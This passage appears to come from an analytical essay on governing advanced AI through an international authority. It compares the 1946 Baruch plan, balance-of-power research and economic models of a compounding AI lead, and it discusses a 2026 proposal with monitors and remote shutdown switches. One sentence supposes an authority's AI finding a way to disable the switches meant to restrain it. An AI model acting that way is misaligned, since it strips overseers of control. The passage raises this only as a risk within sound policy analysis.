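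This protection had two weaknesses. First, it covered only the countries that hosted plants, and the consultants promised security only to the "major powers". A country without a plant would have needed an ally that had one. Second, the consultants counted on "denaturing", a treatment that was supposed to make nuclear fuel useless for bombs, so that the Authority could safely lease it to national power stations. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing is not technically possible, although people at the time believed it was. A modern design that relied on an unproven technical safeguard, such as a tamper-proof shutdown switch, would run the same risk.

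### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the idea of spreading dangerous plants and stockpiles around the world. It also called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. Baruch thought a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave little time for debate.

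This shifted the plan's emphasis from balance to punishment. The consultants had wanted other states to be able to respond to a seizure themselves, while Baruch wanted an assurance that the international community would act. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty the others would be free to respond, if necessary by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe take a similar view of the veto's strategic value. A voting rule can make a response easier to authorise, but states still need the means to carry it out.

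Baruch also reduced the Authority's role in mining and refining and gave private industry a larger one. More importantly for the negotiations, he wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, with no equivalent American disclosure at that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn without losing much.

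The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months after the treaty took effect. Each country's own laws would set the penalties, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a refusal.

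### Why the negotiations failed

Even if both sides had liked the final balance, it would have taken years to reach. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed during the transition. This was a sensible reassurance to offer in Washington, but it gave Moscow good reason to distrust the plan. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, its secrecy about its atomic research and about its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

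An inspection system open enough to reassure the Americans might also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. The Soviet government also doubted that the Authority would be international in more than name. One of its advisers, the physicist D. V. Skobel'tsyn, expected any such organisation to be American in practice. Small shareholders in "Intelsat for AGI" might think the same, since Washington could outvote them all.

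Neither superpower was strongly committed to an agreement. Many American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Stalin was already set on building a bomb. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

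The strategic balance failed in negotiations and was never built. Because this is a single case from an unusually tense period, it is only limited evidence that such a balance is hard to set up, and it is not evidence that the balance would have failed in operation. The wider record is also discouraging. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

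The founders of an AI authority would have to agree on safeguards while one of them was ahead in AI. The leading state could create a real balance by moving chips and skilled staff abroad early, but it would then lose its protection if the treaty failed. If it moved them late, the other states would be at its mercy during the transition.

### Deudney's negarchy

The consultants treated the balance as a practical precaution. The political scientist Daniel Deudney gives a more general reason for wanting one in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy, which leaves states exposed to war, and hierarchy, in which everyone is subordinate to a ruler whom nobody can restrain. Creating an all-powerful government to escape war would exchange one danger for the other.

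Deudney calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the members of a union restrain one another and the centre. The centre may have real powers as long as other bodies can stop it from abusing them, so negarchy is more than a midpoint between weak and strong government. Deudney's article *The Philadelphian system* uses the American Union between 1787 and 1861 as its example. The states gave up independent foreign policies but kept their own governments and militias.

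He argues that technology has enlarged the area over which people need such restraints. Since nuclear weapons can cause destruction anywhere, he thinks security now requires a mutually restraining form of world government. His theory therefore supports the case for an international authority over dangerous technology. An AI authority would have to be strong enough to stop its members from racing, but they would still need enough power to stop it.

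Those requirements conflict. A state that keeps enough chips to resist the authority may also have enough to break its rules. Deudney's American example is encouraging because the arrangement lasted 74 years, but it ended in a civil war. State militias also had broadly the same kinds of weapons as federal troops, whereas an AI authority would exist precisely to have something its members lacked.

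### A modern version

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal from 2026, tries to meet both requirements. It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most frontier compute in a few closely monitored sites and coordinate the development of safe AI there. The proposal builds on "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that states will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Member states would make the same threat against the organisation.

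Some safeguards would restrict the organisation to using advanced AI for a few purposes, such as developing safer AI and strengthening defences. Monitors would track the AI's interactions with the outside world, and members would share the resulting technology. Member governments would appoint the leaders for fixed terms, a parliamentary body could dismiss the executive, and a large enough minority of members could order a pause that the organisation opposed. This design follows the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union, in which a strong executive ran two industries but a council of national ministers could constrain its important decisions.

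If a member broke the rules, the response would escalate in this order:

1. The organisation would restrict the member's access to the most advanced models.
2. For a more serious violation, it would cut off access to all advanced models.
3. In the gravest cases, it would reduce the member's access to compute in general. Each of these steps would need broader support from the other members than the one before.
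4. A minority of members, for example 30%, could use remote switches to turn off the hardware involved.
5. As a last resort, a state with the necessary weapons could attack a data centre on its own. The main sites would be far from cities to limit casualties.

The organisation controls the first three steps, so they are of no use against it. The last two do not need its permission, and they could also disable chips that a member had kept on its own territory. Cutting off such a member's access to the organisation's models would achieve little.

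A counter-coalition is much easier to assemble under the 30% threshold than under the voting rules of "Intelsat for AGI". If 20 states had one vote each, six could halt the organisation, and anyone who wanted to misuse it would have to keep at least 15 of them from objecting. But six states could also halt it for bad reasons, such as extracting a larger share of the compute. The proposal allows for a higher threshold, perhaps above 50%, which would reduce this risk but also make a justified shutdown harder.

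A military strike would not depend on a vote or a switch, but only a few members could carry one out. It might also mean attacking the country hosting the data centre, so that country's reaction would matter as much as the organisation's. The proposal leaves open whether the approach as a whole would do more good than harm, and expresses the least confidence in its plan to win over public opinion in countries that resist joining.

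Both plans give states a check, but they distribute the facilities in nearly opposite ways. The 1946 consultants spread the plants out so that states could replace what an aggressor had seized, while the modern proposal brings the compute together so that states can watch it and, if necessary, disable it. A coalition that used the switches might prevent domination, but it would not gain frontier AI of its own. The advantage might then pass to whichever state had kept the most chips and the best researchers. The proposal would eventually return more compute to national control, under quotas that could change over time and take account of population and need. This would bring states closer to parity than the switches would, if the organisation lasted long enough to carry it out.

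### Would an equal division stay equal?

A uranium plant stays where it is, and inspectors can measure what it produces. Data centres are similar in that they are large and inspectors can count their chips. But an AI model is a set of files, which a thief can copy without removing the original, so there might be no dramatic seizure to give the warning the consultants relied on. If the thief already had a suitable data centre, the copy could be running almost at once, and the other members would lose the year they were supposed to have to respond.

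Copying could also help the founders. A second copy of a trained model costs very little, whereas a second plutonium plant would have required an enormous investment. The authority could give every host country a complete copy and so start with a more exact balance than the consultants could have hoped for. Each copy would also add to the risk of theft or misuse. MacAskill instead proposes dividing the encrypted weights, but then a coalition of fewer than six of the nine founders could not unlock them.

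Equal copies and equal chips would still not guarantee equality for long. The Multi-Sovereign proposal estimates that more efficient training roughly triples what a fixed set of chips can achieve each year, and that improvements made to models after training roughly triple it again, for a combined increase of about ten times a year. Suppose the authority improved at that rate, while a coalition with the same chips but no frontier research managed only five times a year. After three years, the authority would be getting eight times as much out of identical hardware, and inspectors who only counted chips would miss the difference.

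The 1946 balance did not need to be so exact. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons add little further strategic value once a state can reliably retaliate, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. A state with an older bomb could still deter one with a better bomb, but a state with last year's AI might or might not be able to defend itself. Weisiger expects well-prepared armies to manage it, but the authority's newer systems might defeat their defences. The authority's AI might also find a way to disable the switches meant to restrain it, whereas a captured reactor could not help its captor keep it.

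The boundary between international and national control would also move. The consultants wanted to leave as much atomic work as possible in national hands, and they expected new discoveries to shift the line between safe and dangerous activities. In AI the line would probably keep moving toward international control. The Multi-Sovereign proposal reserves research above a certain amount of compute for supervised sites and lowers the limit as methods improve, because fewer chips can then produce something dangerous. National programmes that were legal at the start could become illegal a few years later without having grown.

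The founders would therefore have to plan for repeated transfers of models, chips and expertise, and for regular tests of the switches. Each transfer would reduce the lead of the body that had to make it. A treaty could set the dates, as the first Intelsat agreement did for its own renegotiation, but members would also need a way to respond to a missed deadline before the next generation of AI made the old switches useless.

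## Would states oppose the authority or side with it?

A shutdown switch restrains an AI authority only if some government is willing to use it. Under the Multi-Sovereign proposal, six of 20 members could halt the organisation, but each would first have to decide that stopping it was worth losing its help. Political scientists disagree about how states make this kind of choice, and several have tested their theories against centuries of alliances.

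### Fear

Waltz expected states to balance against power. Stephen Walt, another American realist, thought they balanced against threats, and that power was only one part of a threat. As Schweller summarises the theory, the threat also depends on how near the other state is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This helps to explain why the winning coalitions in both world wars grew beyond the size needed to match their opponents.

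By these measures, an AI authority might not look very threatening at first. Most of the power behind it would belong to its members, and its intentions would seem mild as long as it kept to its charter. But other governments would struggle to judge its ability to attack, because an AI that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them. Distance would offer little protection, since the authority could withdraw AI services from any country.

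Walt (1985) gave two reasons why a threatened state should usually balance against a dominant power in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*. A state that sides with the dominant power has to trust it to remain benevolent, so it is safer to join partners that could not easily dominate it. The weaker side also needs new members more, so it will give them more influence. For example, the Netherlands would have a small vote in "Intelsat for AGI", but a counter-coalition that needed Dutch chipmaking machines might give it a leading role.

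The main evidence comes from Walt's *The origins of alliances* (1987), which found that Middle Eastern states between 1955 and 1979 allied against threatening powers more often than they sided with them. Walt also found that economic and military aid had little effect on alliances by itself, which counts against the idea that an AI authority could win loyalty by sharing its technology. But those states had two superpowers to choose from, so a government that disliked one patron could turn to the other, as Egypt did in the 1970s when it left the Soviet side for the American one. If an AI authority had a monopoly on frontier AI, a government that broke with it would have no other supplier.

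Walt expected some states to give in rather than balance, and he thought this was more likely if they were weak, if they had no credible allies, or if one side had nearly won. An authority with a large enough lead could put most of the world's governments in all three positions at once.

Governments may also recognise a threat late. Critics pointed out that Britain and France were slow to balance against Hitler. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Even if he is right, Germany had spent several years rearming by then. An AI authority could likewise honour its charter for years while its lead grew.

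### Gain

Schweller argued that Walt found so much balancing because of the cases he chose. Walt studied states that faced a serious threat and defined bandwagoning as giving in to that threat. His cases therefore left out governments that were in no particular danger and joined the stronger side to gain something.

Louis XIV of France recruited many such governments before he attacked the Dutch in 1672. He promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary. Sweden joined him, several German princes took his subsidies, and the Austrian emperor signed a neutrality agreement. Most of these powers had opposed him a few years earlier. England and some others dropped out or changed sides during the war, but his payments had kept his opponents apart for long enough that by 1679 he was able to dictate the peace.

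Schweller notes that a strong state may not need its partners' help and may reward them simply for staying out of the opposing coalition. The benefits for countries in "good standing" under MacAskill's plan would work similarly, because those countries would not have to defend the project. MacAskill intends the benefits as a fair exchange for giving up a dangerous technology, but an authority that later abused its power could use them to divide its opponents.

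AI access would also be easier to take back than the rewards that kings offered. When Napoleon defeated Russia in 1807, he let Tsar Alexander expand his territory in return for an alliance against Britain. A ruler could keep a province after the alliance ended, and could tax it to pay for an army against his former partner. A government with access to the authority's models would get a service that the authority could cut off as soon as they fell out. If hospitals, tax offices and armed forces had come to rely on that service, the government would have more to lose each year by resisting. Chips or model weights held on its own soil would be more like a province, since the government could keep them after a dispute.

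Leaders may have private reasons to side with the authority. Schweller describes research by Deborah Larson and Steven David, which found that rulers of weak regimes often side with a powerful foreign state because they are more afraid of enemies at home. An AI authority could help such a ruler revive the economy or watch the opposition. The ruler might then side with the authority even if the country would be safer in a counter-coalition.

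However, a dominant power can lose this advantage through its own actions. In Schweller's account, the coalition that beat Napoleon formed because he kept attacking allies and neutrals, including Russia, Prussia, Spain and Austria, that had tried to accommodate him. An authority that kept its bargains with friendly governments and punished only a few isolated ones might never provoke such a coalition.

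### Hiding

The historian Paul Schroeder doubted that states usually respond to a threat by balancing against it. In a 1994 article on three centuries of European politics, he described states that hid from danger, for instance by declaring neutrality, states that joined the stronger side, and states that tried to "transcend" the danger through law or new institutions. During a crisis in the Holy Roman Empire in 1785, some of the smallest German states appealed to international law and tried to form their own union, because they could not have stopped Austria or Prussia by force.

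Colin and Miriam Fendius Elman, two political scientists, replied to Schroeder in *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995). They argued that a weak state that hides is still protecting itself, as realists would expect. They also pointed out that Waltz had explained that balancing sometimes fails when there are several great powers, because each may wait for another to act. But they conceded that Schroeder's evidence of how rarely states balance was a problem for Waltz's own theory.

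How many states would hide matters more here than whether hiding is consistent with realism. A government could hide from an AI authority by abstaining in difficult votes and staying in good standing. Legal action would also be a natural response, since the authority would have a charter and probably some procedure for complaints. Neither response would do much to stop an authority that had begun to ignore its own rules. The authority would not need the support of most governments, as long as too few of them joined the opposition.

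### Eight older state systems

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so European history cannot show that it applies anywhere else. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) therefore looked at eight cases from other times and places, spanning more than 2,000 years. The cases included the Assyrian empire, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

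A companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), explains how the test worked. The researchers looked at whether one state came to dominate most of the system and whether others had tried to prevent it. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check the potential hegemon of the whole system. A state that allied with the potential hegemon against a local rival therefore counted as bandwagoning.

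The researchers found that hegemony emerged in case after case, and concluded that international systems have no general tendency toward balance. In China, for example, the state of Qin had conquered its six main rivals by 221 BCE. One contributor, Victoria Tin-bor Hui, stresses that a state seeking domination can exploit its opponents' difficulty working together by offering some of them separate deals.

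Kaufman and colleagues also note that states may be confused about which power is the real threat. If several powers want to dominate, a coalition against one of them may help another. A government might join an American-led AI authority because it feared China, and later discover that it had helped create a more dangerous power. Under the 2007 test, that government would have been bandwagoning from the start if the authority was the potential hegemon.

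An international authority might not face two obstacles that have slowed earlier hegemons. First, a hegemon's neighbours tend to resist before other states do, because they expect to be the next victims and can fight on their own ground. An authority that could reach every country through that country's computer networks would have no neighbours in this sense, so no government would have an obvious reason to act before the others. Second, powers from outside the system have restored balances, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. If the authority were worldwide, there would be no outside power to intervene.

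The ancient record may still make resistance look harder than it would be today, because people strongly attached to their own community are more likely to rebel against foreign rule, and nationalism is now common almost everywhere. There are also only eight cases, and they differ greatly from one another. Assyria dominated its region for more than a century before Babylonians and Medes destroyed its capital in 612 BCE. This supports Waltz's view that imbalances eventually end, but many people had lived their whole lives under Assyrian rule by then.

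### Land powers and sea powers

Europe has seen much more balancing, but mainly against land powers. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared how often great powers over the last five centuries allied against the leading state in Europe with how often they allied against the leading sea power in the wider world.

States often formed coalitions against a dominant power in Europe, but much less often in the global system. When naval power became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller. States were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it, and the alliances with it were larger.

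Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what the two kinds of power want. A land power such as Napoleonic France could invade its neighbours and take their territory. Sea powers such as Britain were more interested in access to markets than in conquering other great powers. This would also explain why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991, even if states still cared about their independence.

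At its founding, an AI authority would look more like a sea power. It would have no army to occupy other countries, and it would offer trade and technology to states that accepted its rules. If other governments responded as they did to Britain and the United States, many would want to join and few would organise against it.

The comparison with a naval power becomes weaker as the authority's AI improves. A navy can blockade a coast but cannot govern the people inland, whereas advanced AI might be able to run a country's infrastructure, direct robots and influence its politics. An authority with these abilities would be at least as threatening as a land power. Governments would not get the warning that a massed army gives, because the same data centres might provide harmless services one year and the means of coercion the next.

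An AI authority would also differ from a sea power because its members would have promised from the start not to build their own frontier AI. Britain tried to keep the strongest navy, but it had no treaty in which other great powers promised not to build battleships. The authority's members might feel safe making such a promise only while the authority seemed to be pursuing trade and safety.

States often sided with Britain because they feared a land power such as France, and with the United States because they feared the Soviet Union. Members of an AI authority would have a similar reason to side with it as long as they feared China, or an uncontrolled AI race, more than they feared the authority. If those fears faded, the pattern Levy and Thompson found would be a poorer guide to what they would do.

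### Was there any soft balancing after 1991?

Scholars disagree about what counts as soft balancing. Pape argued in 2005 that major powers had begun soft balancing against the United States because the Bush administration's willingness to start preventive wars had made American intentions look aggressive. He thought they could move to harder balancing if the policy continued. One of his examples was Turkey, whose parliament voted in March 2003 not to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil.

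Brooks and Wohlforth replied in the same year that ordinary motives explained these events better. Governments may oppose an American policy because they think it is a mistake, it hurts their trade, they worry about its effects on their own region, or opposition wins votes at home. Germany's chancellor, for example, campaigned against an Iraq war during a close election in 2002. On this view, an action is balancing only if the state took it to check American power. Other critics, whom Kaufman and colleagues cite, complained that "soft balancing" was a new name for diplomatic friction that had always existed.

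Brooks and Wohlforth make the stronger argument about motives, since most of the disputed actions have a simpler explanation. But a government can obstruct a powerful actor without meaning to balance against it. Turkey's vote prevented the United States from opening its planned northern front, whatever the members of parliament intended. Such obstruction can still have limited effect, as it did here, because the Americans invaded from the south instead and took Baghdad within weeks.

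The dispute would be harder to settle inside an AI authority. Suppose that four founders of "Intelsat for AGI" voted against releasing a new model. They might fear the project's growing power or want better commercial terms. A government seeking partners for a counter-coalition could easily mistake the second motive for the first and approach the wrong founders. Soft measures would also have more direct effects than they had in 2003. The United States could invade Iraq without a UN vote, but the four founders' votes would block the release as long as the project obeyed its rules.

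### Why a willing majority can fail

Even governments that want to resist may not do so together. Suppose an authority has 45 units of power and seven states have 10 each. The seven together have 70, easily enough to outweigh the authority, but any four have only 40, so at least five must act at the same time.

If each state joins with a probability of 0.7, and decides independently of the others, the chance that at least five join is

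21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² + 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.65.

The three terms are the chances that exactly five, exactly six and all seven states join. The coalition therefore fails about a third of the time, even though each state is more likely than not to join. If each state's probability of joining falls to 0.5, the coalition's chance of success drops to about 23%.

The authority can lower these odds by making a separate deal with just one state.

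| What one of the seven states does | How many of the other six must join | Chance of success if each joins with probability 0.7 | Chance if each joins with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays neutral | 5 | 42% | 11% |
| Adds its power to the authority's | 6 | 12% | 2% |

If each state has a 0.7 probability of acting, one state's hiding reduces the coalition's chance of success by about a third. Bandwagoning by one state reduces it far more, because the authority then has 55 units and all six remaining states must act for the coalition to succeed. This is why Louis XIV could gain so much from a few subsidies.

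In the same example, each state has reasons to hesitate. If the other six each join with a probability of 0.7, the coalition has a 42% chance of succeeding without the seventh state and a 74% chance with it. The seventh state might still hope to benefit without taking the risk. If it expects the others to join with a probability of only 0.5, the coalition has just a 34% chance of success even with its participation. A government that wanted at least an even chance would join in the first case and stay out in the second. Whether a coalition forms could therefore depend on how confident governments are that others will join, even if they all dislike the authority equally.

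Real governments talk, watch one another and react to the same events, so their decisions are not independent. If an obvious abuse would lead either all seven states or none of them to act, and each outcome was equally likely, the chance of success would be 50%, compared with 23% for independent decisions. A public rule about what members will do after a particular violation could have a similar effect. Governments could also make promises to act that take effect only once five have signed. This would remove the fear of acting alone, though a state could still break its promise. An authority that wanted to avoid resistance would try to keep governments from acting together, by moving in small steps that alarmed different governments at different times.

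The example is simplified, since states are not equally strong, their power does not simply add up, and one country with a critical factory might matter more than three with large armies. But the example does show that a majority of the world's power is not enough for a counter-coalition if a few members can be tempted away.

### Choosing sides over AI in 2025 and 2026

Governments have already begun to choose partners in AI, but they are reacting to the United States, China and a few companies. None of these can legally forbid other countries from developing frontier models, so the choices are only indirect evidence of how states would treat an AI authority.

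In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that agreed to cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. Members probably joined both to balance against China, which dominates the processing of many important minerals, and to bandwagon with the United States, which leads in AI. Most of the early members were already American allies, so their decision to join is weak evidence of how countries without such ties would behave.

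China has sought partners of its own. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and offered to share Chinese experience and technology with other countries, especially developing ones. This gives governments an alternative to American leadership and lets them bargain with both sides, which they could not do under a true monopoly on frontier AI.

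Dependence on foreign models has led some governments to build more AI at home. South Korea chose five domestic teams in August 2025 to develop national AI models, four months before it signed the Pax Silica declaration. The European Union announced plans in February 2025 for a €20 billion fund to build very large AI computing centres. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, agreed with Washington in May 2025 on a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use American chips.

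South Korea's combination fits none of the three theories perfectly. It sided with the leader for access to technology and markets, but also partly insured itself in case that access became less reliable. Layne would call this leash-slipping. Many governments would probably prefer to respond to an AI authority the same way, since they would not have to choose between the benefits and their independence. But South Korea could do both because its alliance with the United States did not prohibit national AI models. A member of "Intelsat for AGI" could insure itself this way only within the treaty's limits on training.

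## Would the authority's lead grow or shrink?

A national AI programme like South Korea's is useful insurance only while it stays reasonably close to the best AI in the world. Governments can wait and see how an AI authority behaves if its lead is shrinking, but if the lead is growing, each year of waiting makes resistance harder. Nobody has observed an economy with AGI, so the evidence consists of growth models and measurements of how far today's weaker developers trail the leaders.

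### Growth that favours the leader

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world just by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and after a century of equal growth it would still be about eight times the size.

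Davidson thinks AGI could end this stability because it would let a country turn output into labour. A country can build factories quickly today, but it cannot quickly produce people to work in them. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend its income on more workers, whose output would pay for still more workers. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with a formula for hyperbolic growth:

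Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting output, and t is the number of years. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Suppose k is 0.1 and two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1, so they initially grow at rates of 20% and 10% a year. After four years, the larger has an output of 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10, and the smaller has 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. The ratio between them has risen from 2 to 6.

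The smaller economy reaches an output of 2 after five years and 10 after nine. It is therefore always five years behind, even while the ratio between the two economies' outputs grows. Similarly, an AI developer that stayed seven months behind the leader would lose ground if the leader achieved more in each successive seven months.

In this example, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output after five years, so it can apply only before growth reaches physical limits. Davidson calculates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly all of the world's output. He also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

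### Trade, dependence and copying

The formula treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade with each other can grow like one large economy. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If it tried to outgrow the rest of the world on its own, the countries that produce the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it instead. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%.

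The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so an authority that kept their loyalty would meet the condition from the start. But that output belongs to the members, so if several large ones left to join a counter-coalition, the authority's side might fall below half.

No country is self-sufficient. To make advanced chips alone, the United States would have to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, has learned. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterward. If output then doubled every year, or even every week, the leader would soon make up the loss. It could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten a break to get trade terms that preserved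 its lead. In his view, dependence makes pulling away harder but does not prevent it.

Davidson finds diffusion, the spread of technology from a leader to followers, a more convincing objection. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States in the 20th century. As a recent example from AI, Davidson cites OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build, because it showed how performance improved when the model used more computing power to answer. Followers can also buy access to a model and train their own on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

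Davidson expects a lot of diffusion by default, since AI would be worth most when combined with factories, materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they helped build, would then be in Germany. Washington could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

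He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

An AI authority would find some of this easier than a country would. It would have no domestic competitors rushing to sell abroad, and its treaty would already forbid others to develop frontier AI. But its members would own the factories, and each would want production on its own soil. Members might also worry about being outgrown next. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. He doubts that this worry would stop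 a bloc with a shared ideology, or one that could make binding promises not to split. A small shareholder in "Intelsat for AGI" would have to decide how much to trust such a promise from the United States.

If the authority tried to outgrow its own members, it would resemble a company more than a country, because it would start with little physical capital (factories, machines, infrastructure). Davidson considers a company with a monopoly on frontier AI. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so a company that had acquired $1 trillion would need about nine doublings to overtake everyone else. That would take nine months if its capital doubled every month. Davidson has estimated that physical capital might double about once a year just after AGI, though he later found faster doubling more plausible if AI software improved explosively first. MacAskill wants a permanent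 settlement within five years of AGI. At one doubling a year, the company's $1 trillion would have grown to $32 trillion by then, or 8% of the present world total. On these numbers, an authority without its members' factories would need either robots that multiplied very quickly or some other source of power.

A lead could also become permanent after growth slowed. Followers would normally catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, but Davidson suggests that a country far ahead at the right moment could keep its lead by getting into space first and claiming most of the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth.

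### RAND's model of a compounding lead

Davidson's formula has one feedback, from output to growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, presents a model with several feedbacks and two blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The term refers only to economic strength, and Sytsma leaves open whether a leader could turn it into military or political control.

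The model tracks three gaps between the blocs:

- The technology gap (x) is how much better the leader's AI is.
- The deployment gap (z) is how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy.
- The hardware gap (h) is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI.

Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means parity and equal steps mean equal ratios. The leader first enjoys a temporary head start in all three. Once this has faded, and with simpler letters than Sytsma's, the gaps change each year as follows:

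change in x = ax + b × (the smaller of z and h)

change in z = cx + dz − t(z − h), where the last term applies only if z is larger than h

change in h = gy + eh

In the first line, *a* is the effect of the technology gap on itself. It is negative if the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI so much that copying cannot keep up, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The letter *b* is what a bloc learns by using AI widely. In the second line, *c* is how much better AI encourages wider use, *d* is how strongly the deployment gap tends to close, and *t* holds deployment back when there are too few chips to run the AI. In the third, *g* is how much of the leader's extra income (*y*) goes into hardware, and *e* is how strongly the hardware gap tends to close.

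When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if two conditions hold:

a + d < 0 and a × d > b × c

Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years without the other. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, b × c is 0.01, which is less than a × d (0.04), and the gaps close. If *b* and *c* are both 0.3, b × c is 0.09 and the gaps grow. A leader that began 22% richer, with equal gaps in technology and deployment, would be less than 3% richer after 20 years in the first case and more than four times as rich in the second. This assumes investment responds quickly to the better technology.

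Deployment and technology therefore reinforce each other in what Sytsma calls a development flywheel. A hardware shortage can stop this cycle, but it hurts the follower most if the leader spends its extra income on chips, runs more AI on them and learns from doing so. Slow investment delays these effects but doesn't reverse them.

If *a* is positive, the second condition fails whatever the other numbers are, because *d* is always negative in the model. The lead then keeps growing.

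### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations. The simulations differed in the length of the leader's head start and in whether investment responded quickly or slowly. He recorded how often the gaps converged and how often the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

| Length of head start | Converge: fast investment | Converge: slow investment | Hundredfold gap: fast investment | Hundredfold gap: slow investment |
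|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs, regardless of the head start. A longer head start mainly made the diverging runs more extreme. In the remaining runs, the blocs diverged so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

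A hundredfold income gap requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. If the leader then invested a tenth of its income in AI hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire income, which no plausible mobilisation by the follower could match.

These shares show how often each outcome occurs among the combinations of numbers that Sytsma chose, not how probable it is. Every value in each range was equally likely, and each number was drawn independently of the others. The range for *a* matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of it is positive, and a positive *a* always produces divergence. The choice of range therefore determined most of the results in advance. The runs that converged must all have come from the other three-eighths, and slightly more than half of the runs there converged. If the range had ended at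 0.10, three-quarters of it would have been negative, and about 40% of all runs would have converged.

The upper limit of 0.50 is the product of several estimates. Sytsma takes AI software to be doubling in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He supposes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after others copy it. The extra speed is three times the original rate, so the limit is 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5. The last two factors are simplifying assumptions.

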